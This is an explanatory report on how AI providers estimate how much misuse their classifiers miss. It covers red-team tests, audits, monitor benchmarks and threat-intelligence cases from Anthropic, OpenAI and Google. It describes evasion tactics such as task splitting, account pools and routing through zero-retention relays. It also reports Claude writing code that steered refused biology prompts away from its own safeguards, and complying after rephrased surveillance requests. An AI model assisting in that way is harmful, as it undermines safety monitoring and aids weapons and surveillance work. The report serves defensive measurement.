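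A tool like this could make a count of actors too high or too low. One buyer with keys from three providers might appear in the three companies' records as several unrelated customers. Several buyers running the same software might send such similar requests that a provider mistakes them for one group. Similar behaviour is often useful evidence that accounts are linked, but it is weaker evidence when people can buy software that produces that behaviour.

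The forum figures need the same caution as a provider's own counts, because they cover only discussions that researchers can read. Help Net Security reports that discussion of AI grew by 45% over the period while mentions of ransomware fell by 49%, but some of that fall probably came from police action and from criminals moving to closed channels. Mentions of models anyone can download and run privately also rose sharply. If some of the people discussing those models switch to them, the misuse rates of commercial services could fall for a reason unrelated to their classifiers.

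The table gives the likely error in the observed rate for each behaviour, compared with the true rate for the same unit and period.

| Behaviour | Rate by request | Rate by account | Rate by actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns after a ban and stays hidden | Too low | Too low | Too low, unless the earlier ban falls in the same period |
| Returns and loses each new account | Too low if the provider confirms only some requests | Close to the true rate, but both rise with every return | Too high without linkage |
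| Runs a pool of accounts | Too low if most requests look harmless | Too low until the provider finds the whole pool | Too high if it finds several accounts and doesn't link them |
| Shares a relay account | Too high if all the account's traffic counts as misuse | One case, however many misusers share it | Too low if several customers are misusers |
| Uses stolen keys | Too low if the requests blend in | Too high if owners count as misusers, too low if the provider drops the cases | Too low if nobody finds the thief, too high if several owners count as misusers |

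## Testing how much the classifiers miss

To correct its count, a provider needs to know its classifier's sensitivity to the misuse on its own service, which it can't calculate from its flags alone. To find out what the classifier misses, it can plant misuse and see how much the classifier catches, read a random sample of unflagged accounts, run a better classifier over old traffic, or group conversations by topic and look for groups with suspiciously few flags.

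### Planted accounts

In a planted test, a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) opens accounts and misuses them as real misusers might. The provider knows which accounts these are, so the share it catches directly measures sensitivity. If the reviewers don't know which accounts belong to the red team, the test covers the reviewers as well as the classifier.

Suppose the red team plants 200 accounts and the provider catches 60. The estimated sensitivity is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 24% to 37%. The interval reflects only the chance variation in a sample of 200. It doesn't account for differences between the red team's behavior and that of the service's real misusers, which are often a larger source of uncertainty.

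In the invented service, the classifier would catch 90% of ordinary accounts and 10% of evasive ones. If a red team planted 50 ordinary accounts and 150 evasive ones, the classifier would catch an average of 45 + 15 = 60 of the 200, which is the same 30%. Dividing the first month's 1,320 confirmed cases by 0.30 would give an estimate of 4,400 misusers instead of 2,000.

If the provider's reviewers can tell which confirmed misusers were trying to hide, it can estimate misuse more accurately by correcting for each group separately. Dividing the 1,260 ordinary cases by 0.90 and the 60 adaptive cases by 0.10 gives the true numbers, 1,400 and 600. The 600 is uncertain, though, because the 10% catch rate is based on 15 of 150 evasive accounts. The interval for that rate runs from about 6% to 16%, so the estimate could be anywhere between about 380 and 970. And if the provider never catches a certain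 kind of evasion, it has no confirmed cases of that kind to scale up.

Skilled red-teamers are expensive. Cunningham and colleagues report that red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's production system for blocking weapons-related requests. For GPT-5.6, released in 2026, OpenAI had four private organisations test its safeguards for more than a month. OpenAI's automated red teaming also used computing equivalent to running one A100 chip for over 700,000 hours, or about 80 years.

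Biology is especially hard to test this way. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes red teams that try to get past all the company's defences, as a determined and well-resourced adversary might, and says that such work has its own challenges in biology. One is probably that few people are good at getting past safeguards and also know enough biology to imitate someone building a weapon.

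Most red teaming also has a different aim from a planted test. Participants look for any attack that works, so the result is a count of successful attacks instead of the share of misusers caught. The 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's system produced one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that extracted harmful detail on more than five of eight target questions. This doesn't imply a sensitivity of 99.9995%, because many of the attempts were probably variations on attacks that had already failed, and a misuser who finds an attack that works can use it repeatedly.

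Small totals also make it hard to compare systems. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation of Anthropic's classifiers. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average and, if attempts were independent, one or none about 12% of the time. The newer system is probably stronger, but these totals are too small to confirm it. The result also depends on who is trying. No bounty participant fully defeated an intermediate version, but experts working outside the programme did.

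Planted tests miss whatever the red team does not think to imitate. A new test account is a poor stand-in for a stolen key or a busy relay because it lacks years of ordinary customer history. The provider also has to remove the red team's accounts from its published figures, or it will count the 60 it caught as real misusers.

### Reading accounts that nobody flagged

In a random audit, the provider takes a random sample of unflagged accounts, and reviewers read them. The sample shows real users' behaviour, so nobody has to guess how misusers act.

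Such a sample is hard to learn from because it contains so little misuse. In the invented service, 680 missed misusers are spread among about 998,000 unflagged accounts, or roughly one in 1,470. An audit of 10,000 accounts would include an average of 6.8 of them. If reviewers recognise only one in three, because the others conceal their purpose or split their tasks, they will find an average of 2.3 and have a 10% chance of finding none.

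An audit that finds no misusers is therefore weaker evidence of low misuse than it may seem. With no cases among 10,000 accounts, the 95% upper limit is about 3 in 10,000, or 300 recognisable misusers on the whole service. If reviewers recognise one in three, there could be up to 900 misusers in total, more than the actual 680. An audit that finds two cases isn't much more precise. The estimate is then about 200 recognisable misusers, with an interval from 24 to about 720.

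If reading an account takes ten minutes, one full-time reviewer would need about 1,670 hours, or ten months, to read 10,000 accounts. To estimate the number of recognisable misusers to within half of its true value, reviewers would need to find about 16 cases. They would have to read nearly 70,000 accounts to find that many, which would take one person almost six years. The provider would still have to guess what share of misusers the reviewers recognise.

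Reviewers' mistakes can also make the estimate too high. If they wrongly label one legitimate account in 1,000 as misuse, an audit of 10,000 accounts produces ten false cases on top of the 2.3 real ones. Scaling up to the whole service then gives an estimate of about 1,200 missed misusers, mostly because of reviewers' mistakes. A second reviewer should check every case found in an audit, preferably with more information about the account.

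A provider can find more missed misusers in the same number of review hours by sampling more heavily from accounts that came close to being flagged. Suppose 400 of the 680 missed misusers are among the 100,000 unflagged accounts with the highest classifier scores. If half the audited accounts come from that group, reviewers should recognise about seven misusers instead of two. The provider then has to weight the results from each half by the size of the group it came from. Sampling by score helps less with the remaining 280 misusers, who hide best. They are spread across almost 900,000 accounts, and there is about a 60% chance that the reviewers recognise none of them.

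### Running a better classifier over old traffic

Providers regularly improve their classifiers, so they can run a new one over conversations that an old one has already judged. If only the new classifier flags a conversation and the misuse is confirmed, the old one missed it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists offline detection as one layer of the company's cyber safeguards, alongside the model's refusals and live classifiers. Offline detection can also use a slow stateful monitor that would delay every reply if it ran live.

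Re-scanning traffic with a new classifier gives a minimum number of misses. Suppose the old classifier caught 1,320 of 2,000 misusers, or 66%, and the new one finds 200 of the 680 it missed. The provider now knows of 1,520 misusers, and might estimate that the old classifier caught 1,320 of 1,520, or 87%. This estimate leaves out the 480 misusers whom both classifiers missed, a group that may be large if the two learned from similar examples.

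Re-scanning old traffic with a new classifier is a good way to find past misuse because, unlike in a live test, misusers could not have adapted to a classifier that did not exist yet. For the same reason, the classifier will probably catch a larger share of misuse in last year's traffic than in next year's, once misusers have had time to react to it.

The amount of computation needed depends on the classifier. Anthropic's production system uses about one-fortieth as much as the most demanding version that Cunningham and colleagues tested. Much of the reduction comes from its probe, which uses numbers the chatbot computes internally as it runs. To use the probe on stored text, the provider would have to run the chatbot again unless it had kept those numbers.

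A provider can only re-scan traffic it has stored. Under zero data retention, it doesn't keep the content of requests and replies, so later scans can't find misusers on those accounts. Zero data retention now seems to extend to the most capable models. ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline* (2026) records an OpenAI announcement from August 2026 titled "Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models". If a provider estimates its overall misuse rate from stored traffic, it assumes that misuse is equally common in the traffic it didn't keep, and it can't test that assumption by re-scanning.

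A provider can rely less on storage by running a shadow deployment, in which a new classifier scores live traffic before the provider acts on the results. Cunningham and colleagues tested their production system this way for a month. If the old classifier runs at the same time, the provider can compare what the two classifiers flag in the same traffic.

Such comparisons are useful because the number of flags is a poor guide to which classifier is better. Anthropic's previous-generation system refused 0.073% of production queries, and a later two-stage version refused 0.036%. Yet red-teamers found high-risk vulnerabilities in the older system at about twice the rate they did in the newer one. If the traffic was comparable, switching to the newer system would have halved the flags without any change in misuse.

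### Grouping conversations with Clio

Audits and re-scans can expose innocent people's private conversations to human reviewers. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) described Clio, an Anthropic system that looks for patterns without anyone having to read individual conversations. A model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model then gives each group a title and a short description. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category.

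The researchers looked for classifier errors by having a Claude model score a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. They compared the average score in each group of conversations with the share that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but some groups had high concern scores and few flags.

The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material. They flagged 60% of conversations in a group about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. These figures only approximate the classifiers' sensitivity, because a group can include conversations that break no rule. If 80% of the first group broke the rules and every flag was correct, the sensitivity for that group would be 75%. The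 comparison also treats the Claude model's scores as correct, so misuse that both the model and the classifiers missed would not show up.

Clio found false positives too, including requests for help with CVs and questions about security-related programming and Dungeons & Dragons creature statistics. Clio also uncovered a network of automated accounts producing keywords for search engines. Someone auditing one account at a time could have cleared them all, because no individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules.

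Grouping is cheap compared with human review. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. The researchers describe Clio's results as a starting point that needs further checking, so staff still need to investigate suspicious groups, and the estimate doesn't include their time. For safety work, authorised staff can trace a group back to the accounts behind it, so privacy protection is weaker than in Anthropic's general research on how people use Claude.

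Clio can only find patterns that recur across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for detecting rare behaviour, even a single case of extreme misuse. Clio also can't establish what a user intends, and its safety runs exclude certain accounts, including trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements. A provider could use it to learn that its classifiers miss a lot of explicit role-play, but probably not to learn how many people are trying to build a weapon.

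Other safety work has since used similar techniques. The 2026 stateful monitor for split cyberattacks also groups related requests, and OpenAI used clustering to help choose difficult examples for GPT-5.5's cyber safety tests. Clustering can help a provider find cases that a classifier missed, whereas a test set of only flagged cases would favour the classifier that flagged them.

### Published sensitivity figures

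Providers rarely say how many live misusers they miss, but they publish some results from test sets. OpenAI (2025) released o3 and o4-mini with a new monitor for biological and chemical threats. The monitor had a 98.7% success rate in tests, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s latest AI models have a new safeguard to prevent biorisks*. OpenAI acknowledged that people might try new prompts after the monitor blocked them, and said human monitoring was still necessary.

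OpenAI's test set for GPT-5.6 combined borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from live traffic, conversations supplied by its investigators, and artificial examples of behaviour the company had not yet seen in use. Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had not been used to train the classifiers.

| Safeguard | Date | Result | Test cases | Adaptive opponents |
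|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor for o3 and o4-mini, biology and chemistry | April 2025 | 98.7% success | OpenAI's own tests | Not stated |
| Anthropic's probe, weapons-related requests | January 2026 | About 1.4% of attacks succeeded | About 7,000 red-team exchanges | Probably, but not adapting to this probe |
| GPT-5.6 monitor, biology | July 2026 | 94.8% recall | Live, investigators' and artificial cases | No |
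| GPT-5.6 monitor, cybersecurity | July 2026 | 80.6% recall | Live, investigators' and artificial cases | No |
| GPT-5.6 safeguards, six new biology tasks | July 2026 | 93.5% recall | Key prompts written by red-teamers | Possibly, but no details given |

These figures may not be the latest, since OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists later system cards, including one for GPT-6 Cyber. They also can't be ranked, because each test used different cases and the 1.4% measures successful attacks rather than misses. OpenAI gives the GPT-5.6 recall figures without the false-alarm rate or the number of cases, and outsiders can't calculate a confidence interval without the latter.

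The missing false-alarm rate is just as important, since a provider can raise sensitivity by flagging more of everything. Red teamers tested an early version of the system that Cunningham and colleagues set out to improve, and that version refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. High sensitivity with that many refusals would be of little use for estimating a misuse rate, because almost all the flags would be false alarms.

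The GPT-5.6 results also suggest that different checks tend to miss the same cases. In cybersecurity, the monitor's recall was 74.9% for prompts, 79.8% for the model's output and 80.6% overall. If "overall" counts cases that either check caught, two independent checks with the same individual recall would have reached about 95%. A provider that assumed its checks failed independently would therefore underestimate how much they miss.

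### One monitor, two kinds of threat

A single sensitivity figure can also hide large differences in detection between kinds of misuse. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 artificial transcripts of AI agents. Some contained harmful tasks that a user had split into parts. Others contained prompt injections, which are instructions planted in something the agent reads, such as an email, that the agent then follows as if they came from its user.

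One monitor assessed the combined purpose of the tasks in the whole conversation. It had an AUC of 0.96 for split tasks but only 0.52 for prompt injections, which is close to guessing. When Pramod and colleagues instructed the same underlying model to assess the agent's latest action instead, its AUC was 0.95 for split tasks and 0.99 for prompt injections. The improvement therefore came from changing what the monitor assessed.

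These differences affect a misuse count when the mix of threats changes. At a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, another monitor caught 94.9% of split tasks and 22.0% of injections. It would catch about 88% of misuse cases if nine in ten were split tasks and the rest injections, but about 58% if the two were equally common. If the mix shifted from the first to the second, a provider that still assumed an 88% catch rate would underestimate misuse, even if nobody had tried to evade the monitor.

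Prompt injections also make accounts a less reliable unit for counting misuse. As with a stolen key, the account belongs to a victim, in this case someone whose agent was tricked. A count of misuse accounts could include that victim and omit the person who planted the instructions, who might not have an account.

The recall figures come with a false-alarm rate far higher than a live service could tolerate. At a rate of 10%, the invented service would wrongly flag 99,800 of its 998,000 legitimate accounts. Even if the monitor caught 95% of the 2,000 misusers, reviewers would have to open more than 50 flagged accounts for each misuser they found.

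Pramod and colleagues also checked whether the monitors flagged harm at the right moment, after the agent first committed to something harmful but before it completed the whole task. The best monitor did this for only about half of the split tasks, mostly because monitors flagged too early. An early flag can be as good as a well-timed one for counting misuse, unless the provider stops the conversation there, in which case reviewers may see only preparatory steps and clear the user.

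In other transcripts, the agent refused as soon as the harmful request came up. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts. The researchers count these flags as false alarms because the agent did no harm. A provider that counts attempted misuse would count them as correct, so the same monitor would have a different specificity on the same transcripts.

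One language model wrote all the agents' replies in the benchmark and simulated the tools they used, so real traffic could give quite different results. Pramod and colleagues say that good performance on the benchmark is no evidence of robustness to an intentional adversary.

### What a fixed test set can support

Misusers who are caught can try again, change approach or move to another account, but the cases in a fixed test set stay the same. Even a test set of clever attacks records only how people adapted to the safeguards they faced at the time. The red-teamers behind Anthropic's 7,000 exchanges might have behaved differently if they had faced the probe.

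OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the two kinds of test separately. In one, the model faces a fixed set of adversarial prompts. In the other, an attacker responds to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed. Both measure the model's refusals without the classifiers that protect it in normal use, so the results can't be used as estimates of classifier sensitivity. But the same distinction applies to classifiers. If a classifier catches 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, a misuser who tries 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one past it.

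Those repeated attempts can make a misuse count more accurate. A misuser who gets through once in 20 attempts leaves 19 flags, which make the account easy to find. The count becomes less accurate if the misuser learns what works on one account and then uses it on another. The provider may ban the first account and record a success while missing the misuse on the second.

Expert testing shows that a skilled attacker can do much better against safeguards than a fixed test score suggests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, needed six hours of expert work to defeat GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards on all the malicious requests OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version. The institute also found general ways past GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of testing,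 often within hours.

Real misusers would probably find this harder. When testing GPT-5.6, the institute could see the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its policy and its real-time verdicts. OpenAI worked to fix the specific problems the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. These results show that skilled people can defeat the safeguards, but they don't measure how many misusers do.

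A fixed test set still has other uses. It can show that one classifier is better than another on the same cases, or that an update has made a classifier worse. It can also reveal weak spots, such as the lower recall for cybersecurity than for biology in OpenAI's tests, though the cyber cases may have been harder. And it gives a reasonable estimate of recall for misusers who make no effort to hide, if the test cases resemble what those people send.

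Re-running the same test every month also helps explain a change in the count. Suppose confirmed cases fall by a third while the classifier's recall on the fixed set stays at 95%. The provider can then largely rule out a fault in the classifier, but not one in the review process. If review hasn't changed either, misuse may have fallen, or misusers may have learned to evade the classifier. A new planted test that imitates current evasion could help show which.

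## How threat-intelligence investigations find misuse that classifiers missed

A provider can also look for missed misuse by investigating users instead of sampling traffic. In a threat-intelligence investigation, human analysts start from a lead and work out who is behind an activity and what else they did. OpenAI, for example, told Anthropic about a suspected repeat offender on its own platform. Anthropic's analysts then found a Claude account that was producing Kenyan political posts in batches of exactly 50, written to look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. The same person used the same template to advertise retail brands. A single batch would have given a classifier little basis for treating the political posts differently from the advertising, but the tip led the analysts to examine the whole account.

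### From a lead to a confirmed case

When an investigation starts from a classifier's flag, the provider has already caught at least part of the misuse. Other leads can reach accounts that no classifier flagged. Of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report, two were found through outside tips: the Kenyan case and a Russian operation in the Central African Republic. The tip about the Russian operation came from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner. Anthropic credits two more cases to "internal detections" and the other five to its own investigations, without explaining what prompted them. If "internal detections" means automated flags, between two and seven of the nine cases began another way.

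Investigators sometimes find misuse by chance. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT scams range from silly money-making ploys to calculated political meddling*, an OpenAI investigator received a text message from a scam that promised people more than five dollars for liking social media posts. The scammers had used ChatGPT to draft recruitment messages in several languages, which honest recruiters also do. A chance find like this suggests that the classifiers missed one scam, but it can't be used to estimate how many others they missed.

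Analysts can then read the account's requests in order and compare them with outside evidence, so they can count requests as misuse even when a classifier had no reason to flag them. Most of the Central African content looked like the work of a local journalist, but the same user also tracked opposition politicians, forged government documents and had Claude write employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Once the analysts knew this, they could count ordinary-looking radio scripts as part of an influence operation.

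The timing of a request can also reveal its purpose. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles, and divided the work among sessions to hide what it was for. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed. Without the rest of the account's history, a reviewer might have taken that question for part of a student's engineering project.

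Searching for linked accounts has the largest effect on counts of accounts and actors. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to fabricate political news, with software that requested 15 headlines, 3 stories and 15 image prompts at a time. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, which makes at least 100 batches, or an average of three or four per account. A reviewer who opened one account might have seen only a few batches and no sign of the other 28 accounts. Without linking the accounts, investigators could have counted this person as 29 actors.

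Some of the evidence that connects misuse to an account is visible only outside the AI service. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, ran about 70 fake news sites that published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The sites looked like independent local newsrooms, but they used the same hosting, which helped Anthropic's investigators connect them all to a single Claude account. On 11 September 2025, the sites also published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. An estimate of the number of Claude accounts based on the number of websites would have been far too high.

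Anthropic then works out who is behind the activity when the evidence allows. Two Iranian surveillance units held 16 accounts between them, so attribution reduced 16 possible misusers to two. Anthropic has high confidence that both units belonged to Iran's security apparatus, but only low confidence that an actor who tried to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than the security service itself. Anyone who counts agencies and contractors separately has to put this actor in one group, so the totals won't reflect that uncertainty.

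A provider responding to a classifier flag may ban only the flagged account, but after an investigation it can also ban linked accounts that were never flagged. This makes the count of banned accounts more complete, though a ban may have little effect outside the service. For example, a consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant, and a misuse rate for Claude does not count that continued use.

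The last step is to use the findings to improve the classifiers. Anthropic expected the person in Bangladesh to open new accounts, so it built detections around the operation's characteristic behaviour. Such changes help classifiers catch returning actors and others who work the same way, but they help much less against misusers who don't resemble anyone the analysts have found.

### A blocked request about chikungunya virus

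In May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would alter chikungunya virus in ways that affect how well it spreads and evades the immune system. The mosquito-borne virus can cause severe pain for weeks or months and has no licensed treatment. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocked every exchange connected with the request. Reviewers still looked further, partly because the application seemed to come from civilian researchers who planned to do the work at a military research institute.

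The investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to AI models, including Claude. Many of the researchers were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions, in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and sent requests through a service with zero data retention, so analysts couldn't read what its users had asked.

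The platform's developers were less careful with their own work, using Claude through resellers and fake accounts that did not have zero data retention. They described academic researchers as customers sensitive to being blocked. Anthropic writes that the grant request "would have normally been routed" through the platform, which suggests this one took another route. If every request had gone through the service with zero data retention, the analysts might have had little to investigate.

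When the investigation ended in May, Anthropic banned all the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform. The researchers could still reach Claude through partners with zero data retention.

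The platform could already send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. After the bans, the developer changed it to send biology prompts to more permissive models, and checked that prompts Claude normally rejects no longer reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code because the developer presented the job as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals, which many honest developers also want. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit the results. The researchers now described their changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function, which gave a classifier less reason to flag the text.

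| | Classifier alone | After the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Blocked exchanges about one grant application | Also the platform's development and, later, editing of research results |
| People | Whoever appeared to be applying for the grant | A platform operator and dozens of researchers |
| Accounts | Those that sent the blocked requests | All those Anthropic could link, but it published no number |
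| Traffic with zero data retention | No stored content to review | Analysts know it exists, but can't read past requests |
| After the bans | Fewer flags, since the platform sends sensitive prompts elsewhere | Operator back within days, research continuing |

The classifier was right about every exchange it blocked. An audit of only those exchanges would have put its sensitivity at 100%, even though most of the misuse the investigators found was outside them.

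The change in routing also makes later flag counts misleading. Suppose a platform sends Claude 10,000 requests a month, and 400 of them are for help with research that the provider counts as misuse. The classifier flags the 100 most obvious ones and misses the other 300, which are for editing and similar help. The platform then starts sending requests like those 100 to another company's model. Misuse on Claude falls by a quarter, from 400 requests to 300, but the flags fall from 100 to zero. From the flags, the provider would correctly infer that misuse had fallen but would badly underestimate how much remained.

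Counting every customer of the platform as a biological misuser would also be wrong. They all used a service that broke Anthropic's access rules, but Anthropic does not say how many were doing dangerous research. The platform could add dozens of people to a count of access violations but perhaps only a few to a count of biological misuse.

### Thirty days of state-linked research

The chikungunya case can't be used to estimate how common such cases are, because Anthropic chose to publish it for being notable. A sweep is closer to a measurement, because the analysts define in advance which activity and dates to cover, then count everything that fits, whether or not it is alarming.

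Anthropic's 30-day search for research linked to adversarial state institutions was a sweep of this kind. Most of the roughly 35 efforts it found were ordinary civilian science. Including these harmless efforts in the total makes the result useful as a measurement, because it allows the share with notable dual-use potential to be calculated. If seven of the 35 had such potential, for example, the share would be 20%. Anthropic hasn't published the real share, but it must be less than half. A reader who had only the report's five biological case studies might conclude that nearly all such research was worrying.

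A sweep could also help measure how well the classifiers work. If the analysts selected activity by institution rather than by flags, they could check which of the worrying efforts the classifiers had flagged. That would give the classifiers' sensitivity for this group of users, a figure Anthropic has not published.

If Anthropic repeated the sweep with the same rules, it could track the number of efforts over time, but it couldn't add the monthly results to get a total. Suppose each monthly sweep finds 35 efforts, each effort lasts three calendar months, and a new one begins whenever one ends. Twelve sweeps would list 420 efforts, but only about 163 different efforts would have taken place. To avoid counting an effort more than once, the analysts would have to recognise it from one month to the next.

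The 35 are research efforts, and their number may differ from the number of accounts or actors, since one laboratory may run several efforts and one effort may use several accounts. Dividing 35 by the number of Claude users would not give a misuse rate for the service, because the sweep covered only activity that Anthropic had associated with certain institutions. It would have missed researchers who successfully hid their affiliation. It would probably also have missed work that ran entirely under zero data retention, and the chikungunya platform shows that some researchers have zero-retention access.

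### Evidence from outside the provider

OpenAI's 2026 reports also depend heavily on evidence from outside its own logs. The February report describes scammers who used ChatGPT to invent law firms and impersonate real lawyers, then offered to recover money that victims had already lost to fraud. OpenAI looked at the firms' websites and found street addresses that did not appear to exist and no evidence of licences to practise. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms had issued public warnings about the same scam. OpenAI doesn't say whether these warnings were its first lead, but such warnings could expose a scammer whose requests all looked like legal correspondence.

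In its June report, OpenAI does not explain how either of its two investigations into Chinese influence operations began, but it gives more detail about what its analysts found on X. One operation's accounts there had repeated contact with a second group of accounts, which falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. Accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours of each other. OpenAI concluded that the two groups were probably part of the same network.

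None of the accounts in the second group appeared to have posted text from ChatGPT, so they don't add to a count of ChatGPT misuse, although they make the operation behind them look larger. Evidence from other platforms can help a provider find accounts on its own service, but it often also turns up activity that doesn't belong in the provider's misuse rate.

The October report covers a Russian operation that ran a fake research centre in Latin America and an Iranian one that invented seven journalists. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), one of them was presented as an American freelance writer, but Instagram's transparency information placed the account in Iran. A classifier whose only input was a request to polish an article about the Middle East would not have had this information.

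Published articles can also show when misuse happened. CNA reports that OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under the invented names, dated from July 2025 to October 2026. If the operators used ChatGPT from the start, the misuse lasted more than a year. Half-yearly counts would record the bans in the second half of 2026, but some of the misuse would belong in the two earlier half-years. OpenAI would have to revise the rates for those periods after the investigation.

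Google owns Mandiant, a business that helps organisations respond to break-ins, which gives it a source of leads that most AI developers lack. Mandiant's staff can start with the victim and work back to the attacker's tools, even if no classifier flagged the attacker. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) drew on Mandiant's work, the group's own research and use of the company's Gemini model. Google also reported that month that it had found, for the first time, an attacker using an exploit that it believes AI helped to develop for a previously unknown software flaw. Such a case belongs in a count of Gemini misuse only if the attacker used Gemini.

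The September edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's tracker covers misuse of both Gemini and other companies' tools. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, describes the tracker's main finding as a shift from basic prompting to more autonomous use of AI in real attacks. Google also found attackers stealing access to paid AI services. Some of the cases may involve other companies' tools, so dividing the number of cases by Gemini's traffic would not give Gemini's misuse rate.

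### When companies share what they find

Companies that share information can uncover parts of an operation that no single provider can see. The studio behind the fake dating apps used Claude for conversations, another provider's small model to suggest replies for its human workers, and an image-editing model for profile pictures. The image provider might have seen only requests to alter portraits. Anthropic passed relevant details to the other companies, which gave them a reason to examine requests that might otherwise have seemed ordinary.

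A tip can make the receiving company's count rise even if misuse stays the same. Suppose a company confirms 40 operations one year and 50 the next, and 15 of the 50 came from tips through a new sharing arrangement. Without those tips, it might have confirmed only 35. A reader who saw just the two totals would think misuse had increased by a quarter, even though the company's own detection had found fewer cases.

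Sharing also lets companies avoid counting the same actor twice in a combined total, if they exchange enough information to tell that they found the same one.

### The missing number

An investigation team could calculate how often the classifiers missed its cases by checking whether they had flagged each actor before the investigation began. If they had not flagged 12 of 20 actors, they would have missed 60% of the investigated actors. The team could calculate the same rate for accounts and requests.

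Anthropic's September report and OpenAI's June report don't give such a figure, and neither does the executive summary of OpenAI's February report. Even if the companies published one, it would apply only to the misuse their investigators had found, which is not a random sample of all misuse.

Anthropic's report describes one Iranian actor who used free accounts across 16 separate organisations on Claude to develop malware and phishing pages. Claude refused nine out of ten of the actor's openly malicious requests. This is the report's closest figure to a classifier's sensitivity, though it measures the model's refusals and covers only the requests that were easiest to recognise. Anthropic says its safeguards were less consistent when the actor split the work into smaller tasks, but gives no percentage for those.

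In other cases, Anthropic describes failures without counting them. Claude refused to write a report for one Chinese surveillance operation, but the actor rephrased the request and got help identifying ten private citizens for the authorities to target. In a related case, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. These accounts are good evidence that safeguards miss some serious misuse, but they don't show whether the safeguards miss 5% of such operations or 50%.

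### How much outsiders can confirm

The findings in all these reports come from the companies themselves, but outsiders can check some of what happened outside the companies' platforms. The Russian operation in OpenAI's October report claimed to have impersonated education officials in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about a Ukrainian nationalist leader. KIOS's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that a Peruvian news outlet, Extra, had reported on one such event. A Polish member of the European Parliament later reacted to the coverage.

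Outside sources support parts of Anthropic's report. Its account of a commercial surveillance platform closely matches a 2023 investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories, which used a company brochure from leaked Colombian military files. Microsoft separately described the method that a Russian espionage group in the report used to attack hotel guests over Wi-Fi. These sources are good evidence that the surveillance product and the hotel attacks were real, but they don't confirm how many Claude accounts the actors had or how much Claude helped them, both of which a misuse count needs.

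The operators' own records can't fill this gap, because people exaggerate to their employers. According to Business Today, internal reports in the October cases appeared to inflate the campaigns' success through misleading calculations. CNA adds that the Russian operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could falsely take credit for. If OpenAI had counted every operation mentioned in those reports, it would have included some that never happened or that someone else carried out. In the February report, OpenAI likewise says it can't verify the scammers' claimed earnings.

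This kind of paperwork can still expose an operation. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told KIOS that the Russian operatives used AI to save themselves work, and that this helped get them caught. If he is right, investigators are more likely to find groups that use a chatbot for office work as well as propaganda. A group that used it only to correct the grammar of finished articles would leave much less to investigate.

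As with Anthropic's biological cases, outside experts disagree more about what the cases mean than about whether they happened. Attribution is also open to argument. Lautman, in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, suggests that the Latin American operation may be connected to Politology, a Russian influence network. Anthropic linked its Central African case to the same network, so OpenAI and Anthropic may have found different branches of one organisation.

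## Estimating the total from two incomplete lists

If an investigation team recorded how many of its cases the classifiers had already caught, the provider could use that number to estimate how many misusers remained undetected. This method, called capture-recapture, estimates the size of a hidden population from the overlap between incomplete lists of its members.

An early use of this method was counting fish. Suppose biologists catch 500 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If a tenth of the fish in a later catch are marked, the original 500 were probably about a tenth of the lake's fish, so the lake holds about 5,000.

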